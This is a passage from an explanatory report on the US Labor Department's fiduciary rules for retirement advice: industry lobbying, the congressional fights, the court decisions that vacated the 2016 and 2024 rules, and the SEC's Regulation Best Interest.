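A second complaint was complexity. Jules Gaudreau, who ran an insurance and financial services firm in Massachusetts, testified that December that too much disclosure could paralyse savers who lacked basic financial education. He also said the department was asking advisers for data they usually did not have.

The industry also feared lawsuits. Many commenters found the exemption's conditions ambiguous or subjective and expected disappointed investors to base class actions on them. A firm cannot know in advance what pay a court will consider "reasonable", and one adverse ruling could apply to thousands of accounts.

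The department replied that many of the cost forecasts ignored the indirect fees savers already paid and assumed that firms would never change how they did business. The two sides also disputed the size of the problem. The White House's *Strengthening Retirement Security by Cracking Down on Conflicts of Interest* (2016) put the cost of conflicted advice at $17 billion a year. SIFMA had commissioned a study to discredit the research behind that figure, and the Consumer Federation of America rebutted the study in *SIFMA's Latest Attack on DOL Fiduciary Rulemaking Misses the Mark* (2015).

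The objection about lawsuits seems the strongest of these, but it conflicted with the industry's other demands. Firms wanted to sell any product and earn almost any kind of pay, which required broad standards rather than detailed rules. The department accepted broad standards only because savers could enforce them in court. Without lawsuits, it would have returned to narrow exemptions for particular products and payments.

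### What changed between the proposal and the final rule?

The Department of Labor (2016) published a chart of critics' complaints and its responses to them. The main changes were as follows:

| Issue | April 2015 proposal | April 2016 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the contract | Before any recommendation | By the time of the transaction, but covering earlier advice |
| Parties | Firm, individual adviser and customer | Firm and customer |
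| Workplace plans | Contract required | Written acknowledgment of fiduciary status |
| Existing customers | New signature | Customer's silence for 30 days counts as consent |
| Cost disclosure | Projections over 1, 5 and 10 years, plus yearly statements | Neither; most detailed information only on request |
| Products covered | A fixed list | Any investment |
| Firm's own products | No specific test | Specific test for meeting the best interest standard |
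| Time to comply | Eight months | One year, with the full contract from January 1, 2018 |
| Indexed annuities | Could use an older, lighter exemption | Best Interest Contract |

Most of these changes helped the industry. The change for proprietary products (those a firm makes itself) addressed how a company that sells only its own funds could promise to ignore its financial interest in them. The final text allowed this as long as the company's range of products was not so narrow that its advisers would generally be unable to give advice in customers' best interest.

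The evidence that industry pressure caused these changes is clearest for bank referral fees. The American Bankers Association pointed out that bank employees may lawfully receive small fees for sending customers to a broker, and asked the department to confirm that such referrals did not make them fiduciaries. The department named the association in its explanation and wrote a provision allowing the fees. But it did not give the blanket assurance the association wanted, and employees whose referrals amounted to advice would still have to meet the conduct standards.

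For most other changes, the department described the comments that prompted them without naming the senders. It wrote that industry commenters "strenuously objected" to the fixed product list, which left out investments such as hedge funds and property trusts not traded on an exchange. Other commenters wanted to keep the list because some of the excluded products carried very high fees. The department sided with the industry and dropped the list, but promised to watch sales of such products closely.

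Industry lobbying only partly explains the later signing date. Firms had complained that requiring a contract before any recommendation would stop customers from shopping around, and several strong supporters of the contract agreed that it could be signed later without harming savers.

Some claims of influence are supported mainly by the claimants' own statements. NAPA Net, the news site of a trade group for retirement plan advisers, announced that the department had incorporated the group's recommendation on level fees. The claim is plausible because the department did add such a provision in response to comments, but it did not name the commenters in its chart.

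The industry secured permission to earn commissions in 2011, when the department withdrew its first draft and promised exemptions for them. This was probably the most valuable concession the industry won, but it does not appear in a comparison of the 2015 and 2016 texts because, as NAPA Net noted, the 2015 proposal already allowed commissions.

The department's account is also limited evidence. An agency expecting a lawsuit has good reason to show that it listened, and the comment record does not reveal what people said in the 100 or more meetings. Some changes may just have corrected poor drafting. For example, requiring every adviser to sign the contract made little sense when a customer who phones a call centre may speak to a different employee each time.

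Some commenters also pushed for stricter rules on indexed annuities, which pay a return linked to a market index. They warned that leaving these products under lighter rules than variable annuities would encourage agents to sell more of them. The Department of Labor agreed and brought indexed annuities under the contract exemption, although insurers wanted one lighter exemption for all their products. In July 2016, however, the department issued corrections confirming that insurers could broadly use the contract exemption.

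The department gave little ground on the central question of enforcement. It rejected some commenters' proposal to replace the contract with a "customer bill of rights" that needed no signature, and others' proposal to send class claims to arbitration. It also turned down the many commenters who asked for another draft and another round of comments, according to Jones Day's *The DOL's Final Fiduciary Rule* (2016). PLANSPONSOR's *Final Fiduciary Rule Includes Requested Changes* judged that the result looked "a lot like" the proposal, with its harshest parts softened. Even the House committee's Republicans, who still wanted to block the rule, conceded that it might be "a modest improvement".

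### Congress tries to stop the rule

Opponents had been seeking help in Congress since the first draft of the rule. At a hearing in February 2011, members of both parties complained that the Labor Department had not coordinated with the SEC. The complaint returned in 2015, when SIFMA's *Lawmakers* publicised calls from members of both parties for a more coordinated approach. One member asked what sense it made to have "two fiduciary definitions".

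By the House committee's count, more than half of House Democrats signed letters questioning the 2015 proposal. In September, 96 signed a letter expressing concern that small businesses and people on modest incomes might lose access to advice. In October, 46 signed another asking the department to publish its revised text for comment before making it final.

In December 2015 a group of Republicans and Democrats introduced two bills that would have written a best interest standard into law and blocked the department's rule unless Congress approved it. The committee passed both in February 2016 by 22 votes to 14, but neither became law.

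Once the rule was final, opponents turned to the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a new rule by passing a resolution with simple majorities in both chambers. The agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress later authorises it. In *Statement of Administration Policy*, Obama promised to veto the resolution.

| Vote on the resolution, 2016 | For | Against |
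|---|---|---|
| House, April 28 | 234 | 183 |
| Senate, May 24 | 56 | 41 |
| House, to override the veto, June 22 | 239 | 180 |

Opponents fell 41 votes short of the two-thirds of voting members they needed in the House to override the veto (LegiScan, *US HJR88*, 2016). The House had fewer than 190 Democrats at the time, so most of the Democrats who had signed the critical letters seem to have voted with the president. The department's changes may have helped keep their support, though party loyalty in an election year could explain their votes equally well.

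Opponents also tried to block the rule through the Labor Department's budget. In the summer of 2016, the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill for the department with a rider, an added clause, that barred it from enforcing the rule, but this also failed to stop the rule. By August, all of the trade groups' attempts in Congress had failed, and many of the groups had gone to court.

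### Did lobbying kill the rule?

The 2016 election changed the rule's prospects. On February 3, 2017, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Department of Labor to re-examine it. The department then moved the rule's starting date from April 10 to June 9, 2017, and left the remaining conditions to take effect on January 1, 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor's 2016 Fiduciary Rule*. The department later extended the transition period beyond that date.

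From June 2017, sellers were fiduciaries and had to meet the impartial conduct standards, but they did not have to sign the contract that would have given IRA owners their main means of enforcing those standards.

The new administration also retreated on class actions. In 2015 commenters argued that the Federal Arbitration Act, which protects arbitration agreements, left the department no power to restrict class-action waivers, but the department rejected that argument in 2016. In 2017 the government stopped defending the restriction as it applied to arbitration agreements, according to a policy text reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Haynes Boone's client notice *DOL Announces Enforcement Policy on Arbitration Limitation in the Exemptions* (2017) reported that the department would no longer act against a firm solely because its arbitration clause kept savers out of class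 actions.

The contract was still not in force when a federal appeals court struck down the rule in a case brought by the Chamber of Commerce. The court's order took effect on June 21, 2018, according to the Department of Labor's *Conflict of Interest Rule* (2022).

A court decision, rather than lobbying, therefore ended the rule. Trade groups failed to stop the department from issuing it or to win enough votes in Congress to override a veto. A new president then delayed the rule, and judges cancelled it. The same groups paid lawyers to argue the case, but the outcome depended on the limits of the department's legal authority, not on persuading legislators.

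Lobbying helped leave the rule exposed to a change of president. The department proposed its first version in October 2010 and took five and a half years to finish. Firms then won a longer period to comply. Under the eight-month period proposed in 2015, the rule would have started to apply in December 2016, while Obama was still in office. Trump could still have tried to suspend it, but he would have been removing a protection savers already had. The earlier start would probably not have changed the outcome of the court case.

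## Why did the courts strike down the fiduciary rules?

The Labor Department won the early lawsuits over its 2016 fiduciary rule, but a divided appeals court in New Orleans struck the rule down in March 2018, and the government chose not to contest the decision. The department issued another rule in April 2024. Two Texas judges suspended it three months later, before it took effect, and struck it down in March 2026, after a new administration had stopped defending it.

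Federal lawsuits start in district courts, and regional appeals courts, called circuits, review their decisions. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and its rulings bind every district judge in those states. A court that finds a rule unlawful can order *vacatur*, which cancels the rule.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | District court, Washington, D.C. | Upheld the 2016 rule |
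| February 2017 | District court, Northern Texas | Upheld the 2016 rule |
| March 13, 2018 | Tenth Circuit | Upheld the 2016 rule's treatment of indexed annuities |
| March 15, 2018 | Fifth Circuit | Vacated the whole 2016 rule |
| February 2023 | District court, Middle Florida | Rejected the 2020 reading of "regular basis" |
| July 2024 | District courts, Eastern and Northern Texas | Suspended the 2024 rule |
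| July 2025 | District court, Northern Texas | Rejected the 2020 reading of "regular basis" |
| March 12, 2026 | District court, Eastern Texas | Vacated the 2024 rule |
| March 17, 2026 | District court, Northern Texas | Vacated the 2024 rule and all related exemption changes |

### The rulings that upheld the 2016 rule

Opponents filed six lawsuits against the rule, according to Better Markets (2016), an advocacy group that supported it. Judges at the time decided such cases using the Supreme Court's two-step test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If the statute was ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge preferred another.

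The National Association for Fixed Annuities (NAFA), a trade group for annuity sellers, brought the first challenge to be decided. Its members usually sell each customer only one annuity, for a commission, so the "regular basis" part of the five-part test had kept most of them from being fiduciaries. In *National Association for Fixed Annuities v. Perez*, Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all of the group's arguments. ERISA doesn't define the "investment advice" that makes someone a fiduciary, but Moss thought a person who recommends an annuity is plainly giving investment advice in the ordinary sense of the words. He found nothing in those words that limited the duty to people who advise regularly. If anything, he wrote, the five-part test was harder to reconcile with the statute than the new rule was.

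NAFA replied that its members merely sold a product, but Moss cited the members' own sworn statements. One agent described diversifying clients' assets and teaching them about risks and fees. Another wrote that all of the firm's clients relied on it to help them navigate the market.

Moss also compared ERISA with the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. He found it significant that Congress left the earlier law's exclusion for brokers out of ERISA's definition of a fiduciary in 1974.

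The department also had to explain why it was abandoning a test it had used for four decades. It pointed to a shift in who manages retirement money. In 1975, traditional private pensions covered more than 27 million active participants and plans with individual accounts covered 11 million, with professionals managing most of the money in both. By 2013, traditional pensions covered about 15 million and individual-account plans about 77 million. The department expected retiring baby boomers to move almost $2.4 trillion from workplace plans to IRAs within five years, mostly in one-time transactions that the old test did not cover. Moss found this a reasonable basis for the change.

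In February 2017, Chief Judge Barbara Lynn of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled on three combined lawsuits led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Council of Life Insurers and a group of indexed annuity companies. Her decision, *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Hugler* (2017), upheld the new definition as a permissible reading of ERISA. She also held that the department had weighed costs and benefits reasonably and had not violated sellers' freedom of speech. She found that the department had not created a *private right of action*, meaning a right for the injured person, and not only a regulator, to sue, by requiring firms to sign a contract with IRA owners. A Kansas judge had also refused to block the rule, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in *The Fiduciary Rule Faces Threat from Trump Administration* that the courts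 had so far been unanimous.

On March 13, 2018, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ruled for the department in the Kansas case, *Market Synergy Group, Inc. v. United States Department of Labor*. Market Synergy, an insurance agency whose network had sold $15 billion of indexed annuities in 2015, expected to lose 80% of its revenue because the department had moved these annuities under the contract exemption. The court held that the department had given fair notice of the change and had good grounds for treating indexed annuities as more complex than fixed-rate annuities. But Market Synergy had not challenged the new definition of a fiduciary or the department's authority to issue the rule, so no appeals court had yet ruled on either.

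### How the Fifth Circuit decided

That same week, the trade publication BenefitsPRO (2018) described the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit as the opponents' best chance. On March 15, the court reversed Lynn's decision 2–1 in *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor* (2018). Judge Edith Jones wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Edith Clement, and Chief Judge Carl Stewart dissented.

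Jones began with the word "fiduciary", rather than with "investment advice" as Moss had. "Fiduciary" has a long history in the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case, and courts presume that Congress uses such words in their established sense. At common law, a person is a fiduciary only if they have a special relationship of trust and confidence with the client. The department did not dispute this, but argued that ERISA's language, structure and purpose went further. Jones answered that a court should abandon the common-law meaning only if the statute required it to, and that the department had not shown any conflict between ERISA's definition and the trust-and-confidence test.

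Jones found support in how Congress drafted the law. Of the 42 definitions in that part of ERISA, 41 begin with "the term 'X' means", but the one for "fiduciary" lists what a person must do to count as one. She inferred that Congress thought the word's meaning was too familiar to need stating.

The decision then depended on the difference between selling and advising. The Chamber of Commerce imagined a broker with no other connection to an IRA owner who tells her she'll love the return on a certain stock. She buys it and he earns a commission. The department agreed that the new rule made him a fiduciary. Jones thought this was a sales pitch. She reasoned that ERISA covers advice *for* a fee, so the payment has to be for the advice, whereas a broker on commission earns nothing unless the customer buys. She found the same distinction in the 1940 Act, state laws, SEC decisions from 1948 and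 1953 and the department's own 1975 regulation. On this view, the five-part test was a fair way to recognise a relationship of trust, since a client who gets regular advice and bases decisions on it probably has one.

Under *Chevron*, a clear statute would have ended the case. But Jones also held that the rule was unreasonable even if the statute was ambiguous, mainly because the department had used the contract exemption to extend to IRA owners the duties of loyalty and care and the right to sue that Congress had provided only for members of workplace plans.

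Jones saw this as an agency creating a right to sue that Congress had not granted. The Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only Congress can create a private right to enforce federal law. Savers would bring their claims under state contract law, but she wrote that this made no difference because the department had written the duties in the contract. She also noted that the department had dropped the contract for workplace plans because their members could already sue, and she took this as an admission that the contract was meant to let savers sue.

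Several of Jones's other objections concerned consistency. The department treated a pitch to a plan with more than $50 million as an ordinary sale between equals, but the same pitch to a smaller customer as advice from a trusted adviser. Its restriction on class-action waivers violated the Federal Arbitration Act. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress had asked the SEC to consider a common standard for brokers and advisers and had protected commissions, so Jones doubted that Congress expected another agency to regulate those brokers more strictly. She was also suspicious that the department had taken forty years to discover so much power over a trillion-dollar market.

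The opinion left room for some regulation. In a footnote, Jones accepted that some brokers and agents present themselves as advisers to win a customer's trust, and wrote that an agency with the right authority could make a rule for that situation.

### Chief Judge Stewart's dissent

Stewart would have upheld the rule. He accepted that courts sometimes use the common law to interpret ERISA, but thought the majority had let it override the statute's words. Congress had covered advice paid for by a fee "or other compensation, direct or indirect", which in his view plainly included commissions. The Supreme Court had also said in *Mertens v. Hewitt Associates* (1993) that ERISA defines fiduciaries by what they do and so covers more people than the common law did. Jones read that passage as referring only to people with control over a plan.

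Stewart argued that the majority's reading made the clause on investment advice redundant. Two neighbouring clauses already cover people who manage a plan or administer it. If an adviser must have a similarly close and continuing role, he argued, the advice clause covers no one else. The majority answered that managing, advising and administering are different activities, even if they sometimes overlap.

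He also disagreed that the rule turned all selling into advice. A broker who only carried out a customer's order would not become a fiduciary, because the rule required a recommendation on which an investor might reasonably rely. Like Moss, he pointed out that Congress had excluded brokers from the 1940 Act but not from ERISA.

Stewart defended the contract requirement by citing the department's power to grant "conditional or unconditional" exemptions. Congress required an exemption to be practical to administer, in savers' interest and protective of their rights, but did not limit the kinds of conditions the department could attach. He reasoned that the department could therefore ask a firm to promise loyalty in return for permission to take conflicted pay. He saw no new federal right to sue, because state courts would decide whether the promises were enforceable.

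Stewart also pointed out that the majority appears to have misread the department. Jones had quoted the department's admission that its definition could "sweep in some relationships" that Congress did not mean to cover, and she treated the contract exemption as an attempt to fix this. Stewart showed that the admission concerned the general definition taken alone, and that the department had addressed the problem through exclusions inside the definition. The contract exemption applied to people who were still fiduciaries after those exclusions. Jones's argument did not depend entirely on that quotation, though, since the department had separately warned of serious unintended consequences if it issued the rule without the exemption.

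Stewart and Moss seem more persuasive on who counts as a fiduciary. Congress knew how to exclude brokers and did not do so in ERISA, and "other compensation" is an odd phrase to use if only advisory fees count. Jones is more persuasive on IRAs. Congress chose to give IRA owners fewer protections than members of workplace plans, and the department openly said that a central goal was to make its standards enforceable in court. The department's power to set conditions is broad, but it is hard to read it as letting the department supply most of the protections Congress left out.

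Both sides cited the 2007 decision that struck down the SEC's exemption for brokers with fee-based accounts. Jones used it to argue that an agency cannot replace Congress's narrow exemption with a broad one of its own. Stewart used it as an example of how Congress excludes brokers when it wants to.

### The government lets the ruling stand

The Trump administration defended most of the rule in both appeals courts, even though the president had ordered the department to re-examine it. It stopped defending the rule after the Fifth Circuit's decision. The department announced that it would not enforce the rule for the time being, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *DOL Will Not Enforce Final Fiduciary Rule* (2018), and did not request a rehearing by the April 30 deadline.

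AARP and the states of California, New York and Oregon tried to take over the rule's defence, but the judges refused on May 2 without giving reasons (Bloomberg Law, *States, AARP Can't Intervene to Save Fiduciary Rule in 5th Cir*, 2018). The states tried again, arguing that the federal government had abandoned the case, and lost again on May 22 (ThinkAdvisor, *5th Circuit Again Denies States' Intervention in DOL Fiduciary Ruling*, 2018). The three judges voted 2–1 against reconsidering, and all three declined to let the full court take up the states' request (American Bankruptcy Institute, *Fifth Circuit Denies States' Second Attempt to Defend DOL Fiduciary Rule*). The department did not go to the Supreme Court before its June 13 deadline.

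A further appeal might have changed the result. When Moss ruled in 2016, lawyers at Miller & Chevalier wrote in *DC District Court Gets the First Word on Fiduciary Rule* that the appeals courts might disagree and send the question to the Supreme Court. NAFA's appeal against Moss's decision was still pending in Washington in March 2018, so a second appeals court might soon have ruled on the definition. But once the Fifth Circuit cancelled the rule, that court had nothing left to decide. In *Fifth Circuit Vacates DOL Fiduciary Rule*, lawyers at Proskauer were at first sure of the ruling's effect only in the Fifth Circuit's three states, but in practice it ended the rule everywhere.

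But the Supreme Court might well have agreed with Jones. Her opinion cited attacks on *Chevron* by Clarence Thomas and by Neil Gorsuch, who had joined the Court in 2017. A successful appeal would also have returned the rule to an administration that wanted to change it. The more lasting effect of not appealing was that Jones's opinion continued to bind every federal trial judge in Texas.

### From the 2020 reinterpretation to the 2024 rule

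The department's next attempt kept the wording of the five-part test. In December 2020, under Trump, the department issued the exemption PTE 2020-02, whose introduction stretched "regular basis" to cover some first rollover recommendations. The Biden administration repeated this reading in guidance in 2021.

The American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the guidance in Florida and won in February 2023. The judge reasoned that the test concerned regular advice to a particular plan. A rollover takes the money out of the workplace plan, so later advice about the IRA could not make the earlier advice to the plan regular. But the judge upheld the department's guidance on what firms should consider and document before recommending a rollover, as Groom Law Group noted.

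The Federation of Americans for Consumer Choice, which represents insurance agents and marketers, brought a similar case in Northern Texas. In July 2025 that court also rejected the department's reading of "regular basis". But it held that ERISA itself, unlike the 1975 regulation, does not require more than one instance of advice, according to October Three. The holding is surprising from a court bound by Jones's opinion, and it suggests that some one-time recommendations could still create a fiduciary duty if a regulation covered them. In March 2026 the federation said its lawsuit over the 2020 guidance was still pending, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Judge Strikes Down DOL Fiduciary Rule* (2026).

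The problem in Florida had been that the department's policy didn't match its own regulation. The department could fix that by rewriting the regulation, and did so in April 2024 with the *Retirement Security Rule*. Under this rule, a single paid recommendation could make someone a fiduciary if they regularly made investment recommendations as part of their business and a reasonable investor would see the recommendation as professional advice, based on her own needs, that she could rely on as being in her best interest. The rule also covered anyone who claimed to be a fiduciary while making a recommendation. "Regular" now described the seller's business, whereas in the 1975 test it had described the advice a particular customer received.

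The new rule partly addressed Jones's objections. Its test was whether a customer could reasonably place trust in the seller, and it did not make firms sign a contract that IRA owners could enforce. But it still covered one-time rollover recommendations and, through the exemptions, required loyalty and care from people who advised on IRAs and took commissions.

### *Loper Bright* and the July 2024 stays

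On June 28, 2024, two months after the department published the rule, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may no longer defer to an agency's interpretation just because the wording is ambiguous.

Courts can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has held it consistently. That favoured the five-part test, which the department wrote a year after ERISA and kept for four decades. The decision also gave the department some help, because courts must still respect Congress's choice to expressly give an agency power to define a term. ERISA lets the department define "accounting, technical and trade terms", a power Moss had relied on in 2016, but it is debatable whether this covers a question as large as who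 owes a fiduciary duty.

Lynn and Stewart had both relied on the argument that the department's reading only had to be reasonable, and *Loper Bright* damaged that argument most. Moss's reasoning is less affected because he thought the wide definition fitted the statute more closely than the old one. The decision probably changed little in Texas, because Jones had already interpreted ERISA without deferring to the department and district judges there had to follow her.

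Industry groups filed both challenges to the 2024 rule in Texas. Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the Eastern District suspended the rule on July 25, 2024, in a case brought by the Federation of Americans for Consumer Choice. The next day, Judge Reed O'Connor of the Northern District did the same in a case brought by the American Council of Life Insurers, NAFA and other groups. Together, their orders stopped the rule from taking effect anywhere in the country.

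The objections were largely the same as in 2018. In a later summary quoted by October Three, the plaintiffs said that the rule covered one-time recommendations made without a relationship of trust and confidence, and that it imposed on IRA sellers the duties Congress had reserved for workplace plans.

### How the 2024 rule ended

The Biden administration appealed both suspensions shortly before leaving office. In November 2025 the Trump administration asked to drop the case, and the Fifth Circuit agreed, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Labor Department's 401(k) Rule Case* (2025). The plaintiffs then asked the two district judges for final judgment, and the Labor Department did not object.

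On March 12, 2026, Kernodle vacated the rule and the amendment to an exemption that insurance agents use, in a one-page order that gives no reasons (*Federation of Americans for Consumer Choice v. United States Department of Labor*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2026). On March 17, O'Connor vacated the rule and all the related changes to exemptions. According to NAFA (2026), the department conceded in O'Connor's case that the 2018 decision controlled the outcome and agreed that the court should vacate the rule for everyone.

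Some accounts, such as Haynes Boone's *DOL Retirement Security Fiduciary Rule Vacated* (2026), wrongly attribute the order vacating the 2024 rule to the Fifth Circuit. That court dismissed the government's appeal and never ruled on whether the rule was lawful. The U.S. Department of Labor's page, *Retirement Security Rule*, correctly lists the two district court cases.

On March 18 the department put the five-part test back into the rulebook and withdrew the 2020 introduction with its disputed reading. It also said it had "no current plans" to write a replacement. Earlier that month, its published agenda had still listed a new proposal for as soon as May, according to 401(k) Specialist's *DOL Lets Biden-Era Fiduciary Rule Die in Court*.

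Ending the rule in court was also much easier than repealing it. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and justify the change before it repeals a rule, and the rule's supporters can sue if the justification is poor. The department skipped public comment, saying it was only carrying out the judges' orders. The judges had heard no argument in the rule's favour since the government changed sides.

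### Which cause mattered most?

Four things contributed to these defeats: weak statutory authority, the choice of court, the change of administration and the design of the rules.

The weakness in the statute was real, but it can't explain the 2018 result alone. Five federal judges had by then decided whether the department could widen the definition of a fiduciary, and three of them, Moss, Lynn and Stewart, thought it could. The department lost because the other two, Jones and Clement, formed the majority on the only appeals court to decide the question. Democratic presidents had appointed the three judges who sided with the department, and Republican presidents had appointed the other two.

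That makes the choice of court look very important. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several of its fellow plaintiffs are national groups based in Washington, where Moss sat, but they sued in Dallas alongside the Lubbock Chamber of Commerce, the Texas Association of Business and other local organisations. The trial judge there was not sympathetic, but their appeal went to the Fifth Circuit. By 2024 suing in Texas was even more useful, because trial judges there had to follow Jones's opinion, while a judge in Washington could have disagreed with it. The department also lost in Florida, though on the narrower question of whether its policy matched its own regulation.

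The change of administration made the defeats permanent but did not cause them. Government lawyers argued for the 2016 rule until they lost, and both Texas judges suspended the 2024 rule while the Biden administration was still defending it. Those judges would probably have vacated it anyway. In 2018 and again in 2025, supporters of the rules lost the chance of a better result from the full Fifth Circuit or the Supreme Court.

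In Texas, at any rate, the design of the rules seems to have mattered least. The 2016 contract gave Jones some of her best arguments, but the 2024 rule had no such contract and lost too. A much narrower rule, such as one limited to sellers who present themselves as trusted advisers, might have fared better. The department could also have tried to save part of the 2016 rule. The restriction on arbitration was the only part it argued could be separated from the rest, and Jones vacated the whole package.

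The courts probably struck down the rules because the Department of Labor's claim of authority was doubtful and went before a court inclined to doubt it. Congress could have removed much of the doubt by requiring that IRA owners be owed the same duties as members of workplace plans and have the same right to sue. The SEC had clearer authority, since section 913 expressly allowed it to write a new standard for brokers. On the day they won in 2018, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, SIFMA and three other plaintiffs called for the SEC to "take the lead" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Fifth Circuit strikes down DOL's 2016 Fiduciary Rule*, 2018).

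## How did "best interest" become the standard?

The SEC was already working on the issue when the trade groups asked it to "take the lead" in March 2018. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, had invited public comment on the standards for brokers and advisers on June 1, 2017, eight days before the first parts of the Labor Department's rule took effect. The SEC proposed Reg BI on April 18, 2018, about a month after the Fifth Circuit struck down the Labor Department's rule. It adopted the final version on June 5, 2019, by three votes to one, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Rules and Guidance for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers* (2019). Brokers have had to comply since June 30, 2020.

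### Why the SEC chose a separate standard for brokers

In 2017 the SEC was weighing four options, which SIFMA listed in its comments: keep the existing rules, require more disclosure, write a best interest standard for brokers, or write one standard for brokers and advisers. The SEC chose the best interest standard for brokers because, it said, brokers' conflicts could harm customers and the existing rules did not clearly require recommendations to be in the customer's best interest.

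The SEC chose a "best interest" standard for brokers rather than a fiduciary duty because it shared the industry's fear that brokers would stop offering commission accounts, which can suit people who rarely trade or have little money.

It called this fear "not theoretical" and pointed to what had happened under the Labor Department's rule. Some of its figures came from a 2017 study by SIFMA and the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 53% of the 21 participating SIFMA members had reduced or eliminated access to brokerage advice. The sample was small, and SIFMA was suing to overturn the rule when the study came out.

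The SEC received more than 6,000 comment letters and heard from almost 200 people at seven investor roundtables. A majority of its own Investor Advisory Committee wanted it to call the new duty a fiduciary one and to require brokers to recommend what they reasonably believed were the best of their available options, but the SEC did neither.

### Why the Labor Department's opponents supported Reg BI

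The groups that had sued the Labor Department now supported the SEC. The ACLI, the life insurers' trade group, called Reg BI "vastly superior" to the vacated rule in *SEC's "Regulation Best Interest" Effort Provides New Opportunity to Protect Retirement Savers* (2018) and praised it for not favouring one form of pay over another. The Financial Services Institute, after "successfully litigating" the earlier rule, welcomed Reg BI in InvestmentNews' *SEC Regulation Best Interest an important step for our industry*.

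SIFMA (2018) pointed out that it had supported a higher standard for brokers for almost ten years. In 2011, it applauded the SEC staff's uniform fiduciary standard, which required brokers to act "without regard to" their own interests. But by 2018, it endorsed the SEC's decision to drop both the standard and that requirement. Reg BI instead forbids brokers to place their interests "ahead of" the customer's.

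Consumer advocates thought the new phrase would let a broker act partly for the commission, as long as the commission did not outweigh the customer's interest. Supporters of the change feared that the stricter phrase, "without regard to," would outlaw every conflict, including commissions. The advocates had the better reading of the statute, because Congress used "without regard to" in section 913 and protected commissions in the same section.

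The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018) objected to the word "prudence" in the draft's requirement that brokers use "diligence, care, skill, and prudence". It warned that the word came from ERISA and might bring ERISA's case law with it. The table compares the main requests in the SIFMA and Chamber letters with the final rule.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| A standard for brokers only | Granted |
| "Ahead of", not "without regard to" | Granted |
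| No general duty to monitor accounts | Granted |
| Remove "prudence" | Granted |
| State in the rule's text that it creates no private right of action | The SEC said so in its explanation, not in the text |
| Let disclosure alone deal with some financial conflicts | Refused for sellers' incentives, which firms must also reduce |
| Do not require "full and fair" disclosure | Refused |
| Exclude customers with $50 million or more | Refused |
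| Allow 18 to 24 months to comply | About a year |

The industry lost on several details but won on most of the points that determine how much a firm can be made to pay for a bad recommendation. This helps explain why its view of vague standards changed. In 2015 firms complained that they could not know what pay a court would consider "reasonable". In 2018 SIFMA praised the SEC for leaving "best interest" undefined and letting the answer depend on the facts of each case. A vague duty is dangerous to a firm when thousands of customers can enforce it together in court, but it gives the firm room to keep its business model when mainly regulators enforce it.

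The groups had already defeated the Labor Department, but a federal standard from the SEC could still help them against other regulators. The Investment Company Institute, the mutual fund group, wanted the Labor Department to formally recognise the SEC's standard, according to *ICI, SIFMA offer recommendations on proposed Reg BI* (Maine, 2018). In March 2019 SIFMA wrote to the SEC again about whether federal law overrode state rules (*Federal Preemption of State Regulation under NSMIA*, 2019). The SEC left that question to the courts.

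### The four obligations

A broker meets the best interest standard only by meeting four obligations, which the SEC named disclosure, care, conflict of interest and compliance.

The disclosure obligation requires a broker to tell the customer in writing that he is acting as a broker, and to describe his services, fees, conflicts and any limits on the products he can recommend. A separate rule requires both brokers and advisers to hand out a relationship summary, called Form CRS, that covers services, fees, conflicts, the legal standard and any disciplinary history. The summary is two pages, or four for a firm that is both a broker and an adviser.

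Under the care obligation, a broker must have a reasonable basis for a recommendation, which requires understanding its risks, rewards and costs and considering the firm's other options. The broker need not identify a single best product, but a firm's narrow range of products doesn't excuse a recommendation that fails to meet the obligation. Regulators must judge the recommendation by what the broker could have known when making it, not by how the investment performed.

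The conflict of interest obligation falls on the firm, which must have written policies to find and at least disclose its conflicts, and to reduce any incentive for individual sellers to put themselves or the firm ahead of the customer. It must also eliminate sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards tied to selling specific securities or types of securities within a limited period. For example, a firm could not offer a holiday to whoever sells the most of one fund in June, but it could pay a higher commission on that fund all year if it disclosed the conflict and took steps to limit its effect.

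The ban also doesn't cover bonuses for bringing in assets generally. The Chamber had argued that these bonuses give sellers no reason to recommend an unsuitable product. That may be true of the choice between two funds, but a rollover brings new assets to the firm whatever the saver buys afterwards, so the bonus gives the seller a reason to recommend moving money out of the 401(k).

Finally, the compliance obligation requires written policies for following the whole rule, so a regulator can act against a firm for having poor procedures.

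The largest change from suitability is that Reg BI requires firms to reduce some conflicts, whereas federal securities law had mostly required only disclosure. Reg BI also expressly covers advice on which type of account to open and whether to roll over a workplace plan, and customers cannot waive its protections. The SEC can bring a case under the rule without proving that the broker meant to do wrong, which it had to prove when it treated an unsuitable recommendation as fraud.

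### What the rule leaves out

Reg BI never defines "best interest". SIFMA replied to critics that the Advisers Act doesn't define "fiduciary" either, and that Reg BI's four obligations give "best interest" its meaning. That is a fair point about drafting, but advisers' duties rest on decades of court decisions, whereas the meaning of a new phrase depends on what regulators choose to enforce. Even the Chamber complained that brokers could not tell how much weight to give cost.

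Brokers have no general duty to monitor an account after the sale. But if a broker agrees to monitor it, the SEC treats silence after a review as a recommendation to hold, which must meet the best-interest standard. A firm can avoid that duty simply by not offering monitoring.

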